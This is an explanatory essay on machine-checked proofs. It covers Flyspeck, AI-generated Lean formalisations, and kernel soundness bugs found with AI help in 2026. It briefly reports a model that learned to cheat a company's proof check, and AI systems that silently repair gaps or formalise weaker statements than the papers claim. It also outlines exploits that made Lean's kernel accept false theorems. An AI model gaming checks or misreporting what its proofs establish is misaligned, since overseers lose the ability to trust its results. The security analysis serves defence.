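It must therefore be between 0.108 and 0.927, and no cutting is necessary.

The original programs did this with the processor's arithmetic. In Alexey Solovyev's formal version, every addition and multiplication is a theorem that HOL Light proves from its axioms. An untrusted program using ordinary processor arithmetic decided where to cut each box, and HOL Light then checked the resulting pieces. Checking the more than 23,000 pieces took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud. Hales had previously proved the inequalities with an ordinary program in about 10 hours, so the formal check took several hundred times as much computing. Radboud University later repeated the formal check and got identical results.

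Running so many pieces in parallel meant also having to trust a modified version of HOL Light. The standard version can't pass a theorem from one session to another, so the team changed it to accept a theorem that another session had proved from the same definitions and axioms. They used the modified version only to put the inequalities back together, but an auditor would still have to examine it.

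### How a linear program certifies its own bound

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of an expression such as 2x + 3y, given a set of linear inequalities. The conditions on a tame graph aren't linear, so the proof replaces them with weaker conditions that are. For instance, x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2 can't both hold. Writing y for x² gives the linear conditions x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which can't all hold either. Any solution to the original conditions would also satisfy the weaker ones, so if the weaker ones have no solution, neither do the originals.

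Solving a large linear program takes sophisticated software, but checking the answer is easy because the solver can also supply a list of multipliers, known as a dual solution. Take another example from the official account:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.42 and adding it to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83. Since x must also be at least 5, no solution exists. The multipliers, 1 and 1.42, certify the bound on x, and anyone can confirm it without knowing how the solver found them.

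Flyspeck used an ordinary, unverified solver. Solvers round their numbers, so the y terms might not cancel exactly, and a separate program adjusted the multipliers until they did. HOL Light then only had to multiply and add. A bug in the solver could produce multipliers that failed the check, but it couldn't make HOL Light accept a false bound. HOL Light also derived the linear inequalities from theorems it had already proved, because a certificate for the wrong inequalities would have been worthless. For about half the graphs, the weakened conditions were too loose, and the software had to split the problem into cases. This brought the total to 43,078 linear programs, which took about 15 hours to check.

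### The list of graphs, and the weakest link

The remaining task was to show that the list of tame graphs was complete. In the original proof this depended on more than 2,000 lines of Java, which the referees had only glanced at. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow in Munich rewrote the program inside the logic of another proof assistant, Isabelle. They proved that its search can't miss a tame graph, then ran it and checked that every graph it found was on the list. The program sometimes keeps graphs that aren't tame, but these are harmless because they only add to the candidate counterexamples that the linear programs have to eliminate.

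They found that the original list was complete but redundant, and cut it from 5,128 graphs to 2,771. The new blueprint changed the definition of tameness, and the final list has 18,762 graphs. The work also uncovered a bug in how the Java program handled symmetry. The original proof did not use the faulty code, but an early draft of the blueprint did. That draft therefore missed two graphs, and two possible counterexamples would have gone unexamined if the error had remained.

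The team then had to transfer Bauer and Nipkow's result from Isabelle to HOL Light. Isabelle had turned the search into an ordinary program, run it in a few hours and accepted the output as proved. HOL Light doesn't allow this shortcut, and Solovyev's later experiments suggest that the same search would take about 3,000 hours there. The team instead translated the statement of the result by hand, along with every definition it uses, and HOL Light takes the translated statement as an assumption.

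The final theorem therefore depends on several things that neither proof assistant checks. The two lists of graphs have to be identical, which they probably are, because the team generated both from the same file. The two logics have to agree about the result, and the team argues that they must, because it is a finite statement that could in principle be written out case by case. The definitions also have to match. If the HOL Light definition of "tame" left out a condition, the HOL Light proof would assume that the list covers graphs the Isabelle proof never dealt with. An extra condition would be much less dangerous, because the HOL Light proof has to show that any counterexample meets all the conditions.

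Hales calls the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison produced a second translation, partly by machine, but when Hales wrote his retrospective, nobody had checked that the two agreed.

Hales regrets other choices too. The definition of a plane graph came from an algorithm he designed around 1993 without verification in mind. He later had to verify a HOL Light translation of an Isabelle translation of an ML translation of old Java code, which he found very unpleasant. The team also proved most of its lemmas only in the form this proof needed, so other projects can't easily reuse them. These weaknesses make the proof harder to maintain, but only the hand translation bears much on whether the theorem is true.

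### What the referees had missed

The most serious error in the original proof came to light while Hales was preparing the blueprint, before any proof assistant had checked that part. The hardest estimate in the proof divides a sphere around the central ball into regions and treats each region as a simple polygon, with one boundary that never touches itself. Some regions aren't simple polygons, and may have an island of points in the middle. The original proof handled these by sliding the island across the sphere until it could join the rest of the graph, but did not rule out that a ball in the island might first hit another ball hidden behind the region's edge. A 13-page repair shows that this can't happen.

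Hales, Harrison and colleagues list dozens of smaller corrections. Many are typos, but the published text was also missing the definitions of two constants and printed 0.2274 instead of 0.02274. It also cited a theorem for a bound it didn't provide, and fixing this took several new computer calculations. The team corrected hundreds of small errors over the whole project.

The conjecture held despite these errors, so the referees' confidence in the result was justified. But they had studied the proof for years without noticing a gap in its central estimate. Flyspeck formalised the rewritten version of the proof, so according to the official account, nobody can claim to have formally verified the 1998 text or its code.

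### From 20 work-years to 11 days

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, compares Flyspeck with this year's AI formalisations. In January Josef Urban, who had rechecked Flyspeck, reported that AI had written 130,000 lines of formal topology in two weeks. In March Math, Inc. announced a formal proof of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions, following the proof by Maryna Viazovska and her collaborators. It had announced one for 8 dimensions about a week earlier. Hales puts the 24-dimensional project at about 500,000 lines, as long as Flyspeck, later pruned to about 200,000.

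The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was far larger. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in August, generating about six billion output tokens (word fragments). According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

| | Kepler conjecture | Fermat's Last Theorem |
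|---|---|---|
| Completed | August 2014 | August 2026 |
| Labour | About 20 work-years | 11 days for dozens of AI agents |
| Length | About 500,000 lines | About 13 million lines |
| Computing for a full check | More than 5,000 processor-hours | About 560 processor-hours |
| Proof assistants | HOL Light and Isabelle, joined by hand | Lean only |

The saving in human labour is enormous, though the comparison exaggerates it somewhat. Hales's team was formalising a new proof that had never been properly refereed, and spent much of its time redesigning the proof and building basic libraries. The Claude agents followed a well-known account of a proof from the 1990s. They could also build on Mathlib, Lean's main library, and adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects.

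The Fermat proof also avoids Flyspeck's weakest step, carrying a result by hand from one proof assistant to another, because the whole proof was built as a single Lean project. During the run, the agents' shared platform checked statements one at a time and marked a theorem as proved if it followed from other statements on the platform. The team afterwards built all 29,511 theorems together and confirmed that the result rests only on Lean's standard axioms.

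But the code is hard to use for anything except checking the theorem. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude describes it as "not readable as mathematics". About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and after one update to Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. People are also less likely to learn about mistakes in the original literature when an AI system formalises a proof. Hales's team published its corrections, whereas an AI system may repair a gap without mentioning it, as the chatbot did with the faulty factorisation described earlier.

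Running the check has become an obstacle too. Hales and his co-authors encouraged readers to verify Flyspeck's main argument on their own computers, where a recorded version takes about 40 minutes. Checking the Fermat proof takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores with 512 gigabytes of memory. Kevin Buzzard is as well qualified as anyone to examine it, and has a five-year grant to formalise the theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He writes in his Xena post that he put the code in a sandbox in case it deleted his files. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a larger machine.

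## How a proof checker earns trust, and how it has failed

Mathematicians who accept the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture or Fermat's Last Theorem trust that a kernel checked it correctly. A kernel, like any program, can have bugs. In the summer of 2026, people using AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false theorems, which revived an old disagreement about how to build proof assistants.

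### Two kernel designs

The older design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner and his colleagues developed in the 1970s. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who first developed Isabelle, tells its history in *50 years of proof assistants*. Milner designed a programming language, ML, for LCF. In ML, a programmer can declare a kind of data that only certain functions can create. In an LCF-style proof assistant, theorems are data of this kind, and the functions that create them are the rules of logic in the kernel.

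Suppose a user wants to prove that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. The user's program calls the kernel's functions one after another:

1. Assume "A and B".
2. Derive B from the assumption.
3. Derive A from the assumption.
4. Join these results into "B and A".
5. Withdraw the assumption, which leaves "if A and B, then B and A".

Each call returns a theorem, and no other code can make one. A badly written program might call the functions in a useless order, but it can't produce a theorem that the rules don't allow. The program can also discard each step once it has the next one, which saves memory. HOL Light and Isabelle work this way. But a theorem normally exists only inside the running program, so the Flyspeck team had to modify HOL Light before they could pass theorems between sessions.

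Lean and Rocq instead build a proof object, a complete record of the proof, and give it to the kernel to check. In these systems a statement is a type, meaning a description of a kind of data, and a proof of the statement is data of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair (a, b), where a is a proof of A and b is a proof of B. The proof of the theorem in the example is then a very short function that turns any pair (a, b) into (b, a). The kernel works out the type of this function and checks that it matches the statement.

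Because Lean keeps the proof object, anyone can save it and recheck it with a different program. But proof objects can take up a lot of memory, and the kernel has to handle everything that might appear in one.

### From source text to verdict

People rarely write Lean's proof objects themselves. They write instructions such as "finish this by routine arithmetic", and a part of Lean called the elaborator carries them out, fills in missing details and builds the object. The kernel then checks whether the object proves the statement. If it does, Lean adds the theorem to its record of accepted results, and the editor shows a blue double tick.

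The tick guarantees less than a newcomer might expect, and The Lean Language Reference recommends further checks for proofs from less trusted sources:

- **List the axioms.** A theorem can get a tick even if it relies on an earlier theorem with an unfinished proof, because Lean treats the gap as an axiom. A finished proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Replay the stored proofs.** Lean saves accepted theorems to disk, and a separate tool can run them through the kernel again. This catches code that added a theorem to the record without having the kernel check it.
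- **Use comparator with a second kernel.** Comparator, the tool described earlier, also guards against code that attacks the computer or changes how Lean interprets the statement.

These precautions are necessary because a Lean file can contain metaprograms, which are programs that build proof objects directly. On 22 July 2026, according to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, the developers fixed a bug that let a malicious metaprogram make the kernel accept any theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. This only worked if the metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, so people who used comparator were safe.

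Lean can also accept false theorems when its kernel has no fault. Long calculations are slow in the kernel, so Lean lets a proof run them as compiled code and accept the answer. Readers must then trust the compiler as well, along with any fast replacements that programmers have written for library functions. Isabelle used a similar shortcut for Flyspeck's list of graphs. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a tiny, nonsensical proof that Lean had accepted. The proof used a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text, which the security company had found while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. Recent versions of Lean record each compiled calculation as a separate axiom, so a reader who lists a proof's axioms can see whether it depends on one.

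### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

Ramana Kumar published the false disproof on 25 July 2026. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can't be true. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a kernel that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement. The developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

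The bug was in how the kernel handled nested definitions. Lean users define many types by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a family tree could be a person together with a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because the new type appears inside another type, a list. The kernel converts nested definitions into simpler ones, and the conversion dropped some parts before the kernel had checked them. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust, did check those parts. The outdated version of Nanoda still accepted the false proof because those parts contained another kind of expression, which that version didn't check fully.

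Ordinary Lean code can't trigger the bug, because the elaborator would reject the faulty expression. The "disproof" avoided the elaborator by sending the definition directly to the kernel. Some people proposed restricting metaprograms in response, but de Moura argues that an attacker could still write the stored proof files directly or tamper with the computer's memory. He is right that restricting metaprograms would be a poor defence, since a kernel should reject bad proofs whatever software produced them.

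Lean's release notes (2026) for the fix warned that the bug worked even against comparator, and advised people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. Another existing kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped, because Mario Carneiro wrote it by translating much of the official C++ kernel into Lean and copied the faulty treatment of nested definitions. His paper *Lean4Lean* (2024) acknowledges reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean. The advantage of Lean is that it is also a proof assistant, so people can use it to prove the kernel correct. In July that proof didn't yet cover nested definitions. De Moura says finishing it would have exposed the bug.

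### The bug hunt

Lean's kernel had a very good record before this. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody ever found a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept a false theorem, in Lean 3, the previous major version. But nobody had searched for one with the AI systems of 2026, so the record was weaker evidence than it seemed.

After the Collatz incident, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for more faults. Lean's release notes (2026) for 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the Collatz bug and the one from 22 July. The Collatz bug and one of the new ones could also get past comparator if it used only the official kernel.

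De Moura published a second postmortem, about the wider bug hunt, on 24 August. Lean's September release notes (2026) then described three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. In one, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change later answers. In another, it skipped a safeguard when it couldn't classify an expression, instead of rejecting the proof. The third was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs. A counter there could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data, even though the kernel's logic was correct. All three require deliberately constructed input.

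### Is a second checker worth having?

Lean (2026) had said in a June talk that disagreement between independent kernels "exposes bugs that neither would catch alone". After the Collatz proof got past two kernels, Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proof objects to towing a spare car in case yours breaks down, only to find that towing it caused the breakdown and the spare doesn't work either. But two days later de Moura wrote that checking with a second kernel still works, because fooling both had required two distinct bugs.

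The bug hunt gives some evidence on who was right. These are the published faults that nanoda had a chance to stop after the official kernel, running separately from the untrusted code, had let a bad proof through:

| Fault | Fixed in | Did nanoda stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked parts of nested definitions (Collatz) | July | Yes, but a week-old version didn't |
| Failure to recognise some propositions | August | Yes |
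| Comparisons affected by earlier ones | September | Yes |
| Safeguard skipped for unclassified expressions | September | No |
| Overflowing memory counter | September | Yes, because it doesn't use Lean's runtime |

An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped four of the five, which is a good reason to run it. But the published accounts don't credit nanoda with discovering any of these bugs. People and AI systems found them by searching, so Paulson's historical claim is still close to true. The skipped safeguard also weakens de Moura's argument, since the same false proof got past both kernels, apparently because they had the same gap. The developers believe lean4lean doesn't have this gap, although it had copied the Collatz bug from the official kernel.

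Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Proof assistants based on simple type theory, such as HOL Light, start from a few basic principles. Their developers construct recursive functions and complicated data types from those principles outside the kernel, where a mistake can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson, who has done a lot of this work, describes it as extremely tedious. Lean and Rocq build many of these features into the kernel, and both have had soundness bugs there. Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people who care most about soundness, and concedes that Isabelle has had more bugs than either.

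This argument seems stronger than his argument against second checkers, since the Collatz bug was in the kind of feature he has in mind. But there is still a case for a second checker even when the kernel is small. In a discussion with Paulson on an Isabelle mailing list, Makarius, one of Isabelle's main developers, wanted an independent checker, written in another programming language, for the logic that Isabelle shares with the HOL systems. Paulson suggested also making proofs readable, so that a mathematician could inspect them. That would help with a proof like Gonthier's, but hardly with Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

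It isn't clear how urgent the threat is. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. The Meituan model described earlier did learn to cheat, but it exploited the company's own check rather than the kernel. A model trained for long enough against the kernel might find kernel bugs too, since AI systems showed over the summer that they can find them.

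### A kernel with a proof

The developers responded by making it easier to use several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a single command now exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel inside a sandbox. A stricter "paranoid" setting adds four more kernels and a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. Programmers have submitted kernels to a public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena, which had 36 by December.

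Adding more kernels makes it harder for a false proof to get past all of them, but doesn't rule it out. Breitner thought the real fix was a verified kernel, one with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Carneiro had been working towards this for years with lean4lean. On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to help him try a different approach.

His first idea was a checker that justifies each of its steps, as it runs, in a simpler system based on set theory. This would give a separate guarantee for each proof the checker accepted, though it wouldn't prove that the checker was always right. After a few weeks it could handle a large part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical, and he gave it up. One piece survived as a separate tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the results behave correctly. This is much like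 the work Paulson recommends, done outside the kernel. The tool also caught both attacks that an OpenAI agent had built on the comparison bug.

Breitner eventually produced a verified kernel called con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner. Con-leche checks Mathlib with about 31% fewer processor instructions than the official kernel, and finishes in about 100 seconds using eight threads. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche and other checkers to check it.

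Claude proved that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model interprets each type as a set and each proof as a member of the set for its statement. It interprets False as the empty set, so if con-leche accepted a proof of False, that proof would have to be a member of the empty set, which is impossible.

But the proof assumes that the set theory is itself consistent. It follows a model that Carneiro built earlier using standard set theory and inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. Hales also points to a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that uses the same large sets to translate between set theory and a type theory like Lean's. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.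 Most mathematicians consider a contradiction in this set theory much less likely than another bug in a C++ program.

### Who checks the proof of the checker?

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. This looks circular, since people wanted con-leche because they had lost some confidence in that kernel.

The circle is less damaging than it looks, because the official kernel only has to be right about one proof to support con-leche. To protect people from untrusted proofs, it would have to be right about every proof anyone could construct, including those built to exploit its bugs. The bugs found over the summer needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest proof is very unlikely to depend on one. Anyone can also recheck this proof with other kernels and study it for as long as they like. Having con-leche check its own proof would add much less assurance,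 since a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof about itself.

An AI system wrote the proof, which remains a worry and makes Breitner's supervision important. Someone also has to check that the theorem's formal statement describes the program people actually run, because a valid proof of a weaker statement would be little help.

Breitner hoped that a verified checker would also settle doubts about Lean's logic itself, but it can do so only in part. If the logic were inconsistent, Lean could prove anything, including that con-leche is consistent. A reader who doubts the logic would have to follow the set-theoretic argument on paper or check it in a proof assistant with a different logic.

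### What people still have to trust

The proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but not the compiler that turns it into a working program or the runtime that program depends on. In April 2026, *who watches the watchers*, on the blog kirancodes, described how a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory error in Lean's runtime while it was running a program with a proof of correctness. The proof was valid but didn't cover the runtime.

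Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows con-leche's algorithm. Rust's compiler and runtime are unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's, so con-ron should reject a bad proof that con-leche accepts because of such a fault. But the two kernels share an algorithm and a consistency proof, so if that proof has a flaw, both may be wrong in the same way. Nanoda is the better safeguard against that. All the kernels also read the same exported version of the project, so a mistake in the export could invalidate all their checks.

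Candle, Paulson's preferred system, goes further in this respect. It is a verified version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML, a version of ML with a verified compiler. De Moura says his team wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler too. Arthur Adjedj is simplifying the official kernel's logic, and Breitner updates con-leche and its proof to match. Every such verification still requires people to trust some hardware, software and mathematical assumptions, but these can be ones that many others have tested for other reasons.

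The size of the new proofs is a more immediate problem. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem has more than 50 million, and some people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura says the current way of running external kernels can't cope with projects this large.

Kernel speed probably isn't the main obstacle. At the rate con-leche checks Mathlib, 50 million lines would take a little over half an hour and a billion about 11 hours. These estimates are rough because some lines take far more checking than others. De Moura proposes more compact export files, and incremental checking so that an external kernel doesn't have to start again after every change. Paulson's complaint about the size of proof objects is strongest here. An LCF-style system avoids the problem by not keeping proof objects, but then a second kernel has nothing to check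 unless someone has recorded the steps.

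## Whether the checked theorem is the one that was claimed

Even a perfect kernel could only confirm that a proof establishes its formal statement. A person still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the claim in the paper.

In a November 2026 post on the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard disagrees both with people who think a paper with Lean code must be correct and with people who think kernel bugs and cheating AI systems make the code almost worthless as evidence. He proposes asking four questions in order about a Lean project, especially an AI-generated one, before calling its theorem correct. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and the second is whether the code compiles. Anyone with a large enough computer can answer the second, but answering the first takes someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics.

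### Small slips in a statement

Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false only because it lets a, b and c be 0, and requiring them to be greater than 0 repairs it. It is more dangerous to make a statement too weak. Suppose somebody fixes the problem with zero but types n ≥ c instead of n ≥ 3. The new statement, that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ whenever n ≥ c, is true and has a short proof:

1. If a or b is at least c, then aⁿ + bⁿ is bigger than cⁿ. So suppose both are smaller than c, and let b be the larger of the two.
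2. Then c is at least b + 1, so cⁿ is at least (b + 1)ⁿ, which is at least bⁿ + n·bⁿ⁻¹.
3. Since n ≥ c, n is greater than b, so n·bⁿ⁻¹ is greater than bⁿ.
4. So cⁿ is greater than 2bⁿ, which is at least aⁿ + bⁿ.

Lean would accept this proof. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and the blue tick would think that a page of school algebra had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

A statement can also look right and be wrong because of a definition elsewhere. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, tests seven tiny Lean files, six of them misleading. Listing the axioms or replaying the stored proof exposes three of the six. The other three pass every automated check, including a run through nanoda, and a reader can catch them only by reading the definitions. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only number is 0, so "2" and "5" are both names for 0. Another redefines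 the plus sign to add an extra 1. The third leaves out the requirement that a prime be at least 2, which makes 1 a prime.

### When the statement takes thousands of lines

A Lean expert can read Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem at a glance, because it uses only whole numbers and arithmetic. Many theorems involve concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet have, which somebody must define first. Buzzard's example is the Hodge conjecture, which concerns the features of certain shapes that come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. A contributor has proposed a formal statement of it for Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection. The statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

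The classification of finite simple groups raises the same difficulty for a theorem that already has a formal proof. A group is a mathematical description of symmetries, such as the 48 rotations and reflections of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

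The AI company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of this theorem. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The statement's meaning depends on about 5,600 of these lines, which define everything it mentions, including the sporadic groups. Buzzard writes that he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of those groups.

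He thinks by far the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. Since the Monster is a finite simple group, the formal statement would then be false, and nobody could prove it without exploiting a bug.

This is good evidence that nothing is missing from the list, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that make the theorem weaker. If the definition of one family were so broad that it covered every finite simple group, the statement would be true but almost trivial. If the definition of "simple" were too strict, the theorem would apply to fewer groups than it should. The evidence is also weaker if the AI system that wrote the proof could change the definitions whenever it got stuck.

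We can look for such mistakes by proving other facts about the definitions. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. A formal proof that the library's version also has 7,920 would make an error in that definition much less likely.

Buzzard's argument works best for theorems that mathematicians already accept. They were confident of the classification before Axiom formalised it, so the formal proof is mostly evidence about the translation. With a new result, the formal proof has to support both the theorem and the translation. If the proof is surprisingly easy, the problem might be easier than people thought, or the formal statement might contain an error, such as c typed instead of 3.

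### OpenAI's October release

Nearly all of the 722 papers that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 were about new results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company included Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and planned to add more. It is hard to say how many papers have a checked main theorem, because people have counted different things. One of the earliest counts comes from Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article.

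| Source and date | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Actu Alt Plus, 8 October | Papers whose main result has a Lean check | 162 of 722 (22%) |
| Leech and colleagues, 10 October | Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Xena, 12 November | Papers with some Lean code | About 45% of 722 |
| Xena, 12 November | Theorems with Lean code | 290 |
| Xena, 12 November | Theorems among those 290 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem | About 38 |

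The first two figures probably describe much the same set of proofs. The 722 papers cover 372 problems, often several to a problem, and 162 is about 44% of 372. Buzzard's figures are higher partly because he counts any Lean code, and OpenAI may also have added code in the meantime. His two totals don't quite match, since 290 is only 40% of 722.

The 38 cases are the clearest examples of a mismatch. Paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive but isn't the conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggests that the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem. OpenAI never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who sees a paper and a Lean file side by side could easily assume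 that the file verifies the paper. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalisations were complete.

Buzzard has no reason to believe the papers will fail his tests, and says only that people haven't yet done the tests systematically. This seems a little generous, given the 38. A month earlier, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) were less favourable, writing in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the papers and their formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways".

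The papers without Lean code may contain more familiar errors, in the proofs themselves. OpenAI withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean is very good at catching this kind of mistake. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

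Other papers in the release also depend on each other. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof uses two other new results from the release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. An error in either could invalidate this proof too.

### A true theorem can come with a wrong paper

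Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may still be wrong. In the cubic example described earlier, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot a true theorem whose written proof contained a wrong factorisation, and the chatbot returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation.

This can happen because the AI system usually revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof only as a guide. Nothing in this process tests whether the two proofs follow the same reasoning. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

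A correct proof can also change in translation to Lean. Bastounis and colleagues gave the chatbot a proof about symmetric matrices, which are square tables of numbers that stay the same when reflected across the main diagonal. The proof shows that if you multiply such a matrix by itself, the diagonal entries of the result never add up to a negative number. The written version first changes coordinates so that the numbers off the diagonal become zero. The Lean version instead shows directly that the total is a sum of squares. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, c), for example, the total is a² + 2b² + c². Both arguments are valid, but Lean has checked only the second.

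The same thing happened with a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with some quantity becoming infinite in finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ in Lemma 8.6.

The lemma concerns a smooth function F on a square whose opposite edges are joined, and another function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction is F. It uses the derivatives of F to limit how large φ and its first m derivatives can be. The paper needs four more derivatives of F than it controls for φ, or m + 4 in total, while the Lean version needs m + 5. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k made up of two whole numbers. The paper's argument goes roughly as follows:

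1. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴ as the frequency grows.
2. Going from F to φ can make each wave larger by a factor of about |k|.
3. Taking m derivatives of φ can add a further factor of |k|ᵐ.
4. The waves that remain shrink like 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, any power above 2 is enough to make the total finite.

The Lean proof instead uses a general result that leaves waves shrinking like 1/|k|⁴, and this costs one more derivative.

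This mismatch looks harmless. F has derivatives of every order, so its fifth derivative exists, and the Lean proof of the final theorem doesn't need the stronger bound. The paper's calculation also seems to be right. But anyone using the paper's version of Lemma 8.6 elsewhere can't cite the Lean code as a check on it.

Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference in an estimate of the fluid's pressure. The Lean version uses a different method and reaches a bound that includes an additional quantity, and the paper's bound doesn't follow from the Lean bound.

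They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Avigad and colleagues also have little doubt about the result, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. So the mismatches matter little to someone who only wants to know whether a flow can blow up, but more to someone who wants to learn the method from the paper or train an AI system on it.

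### A limit on automatic translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They imagine a textbook that lists a large family of polynomial equations, each involving a number n and some unknowns. The textbook's author picks one equation and takes the smallest n for which it has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

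The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if such an n exists, so a faithful translator would have to find out whether one does. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The translator's question is even harder, because for a suitable list, no program could answer it in every case, even using a device that could always tell whether an ordinary program will stop.

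A program that keeps trying until Lean accepts something can still prove a different theorem from the one claimed. For example, the equation x + y − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no smallest n without one. But the Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The translation therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, which turns a claim about a number that doesn't exist into a true claim about 1. Lean's libraries use many default values like this because they make proofs more convenient. In Lean, 1/0 equals 0, so a formula that looks familiar can mean something unexpected.

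The impossibility result is much less discouraging in practice than it sounds. No single program can handle every possible text, but one might still handle nearly all the texts people actually write. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will stop, but programmers often prove that a particular program does. A translator could also leave a doubtful passage untranslated, or add "suppose such an n exists" as a visible assumption. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator would sometimes have to answer "I don't know". The result also doesn't cast doubt on any theorem whose formal statement a person has read and understood.

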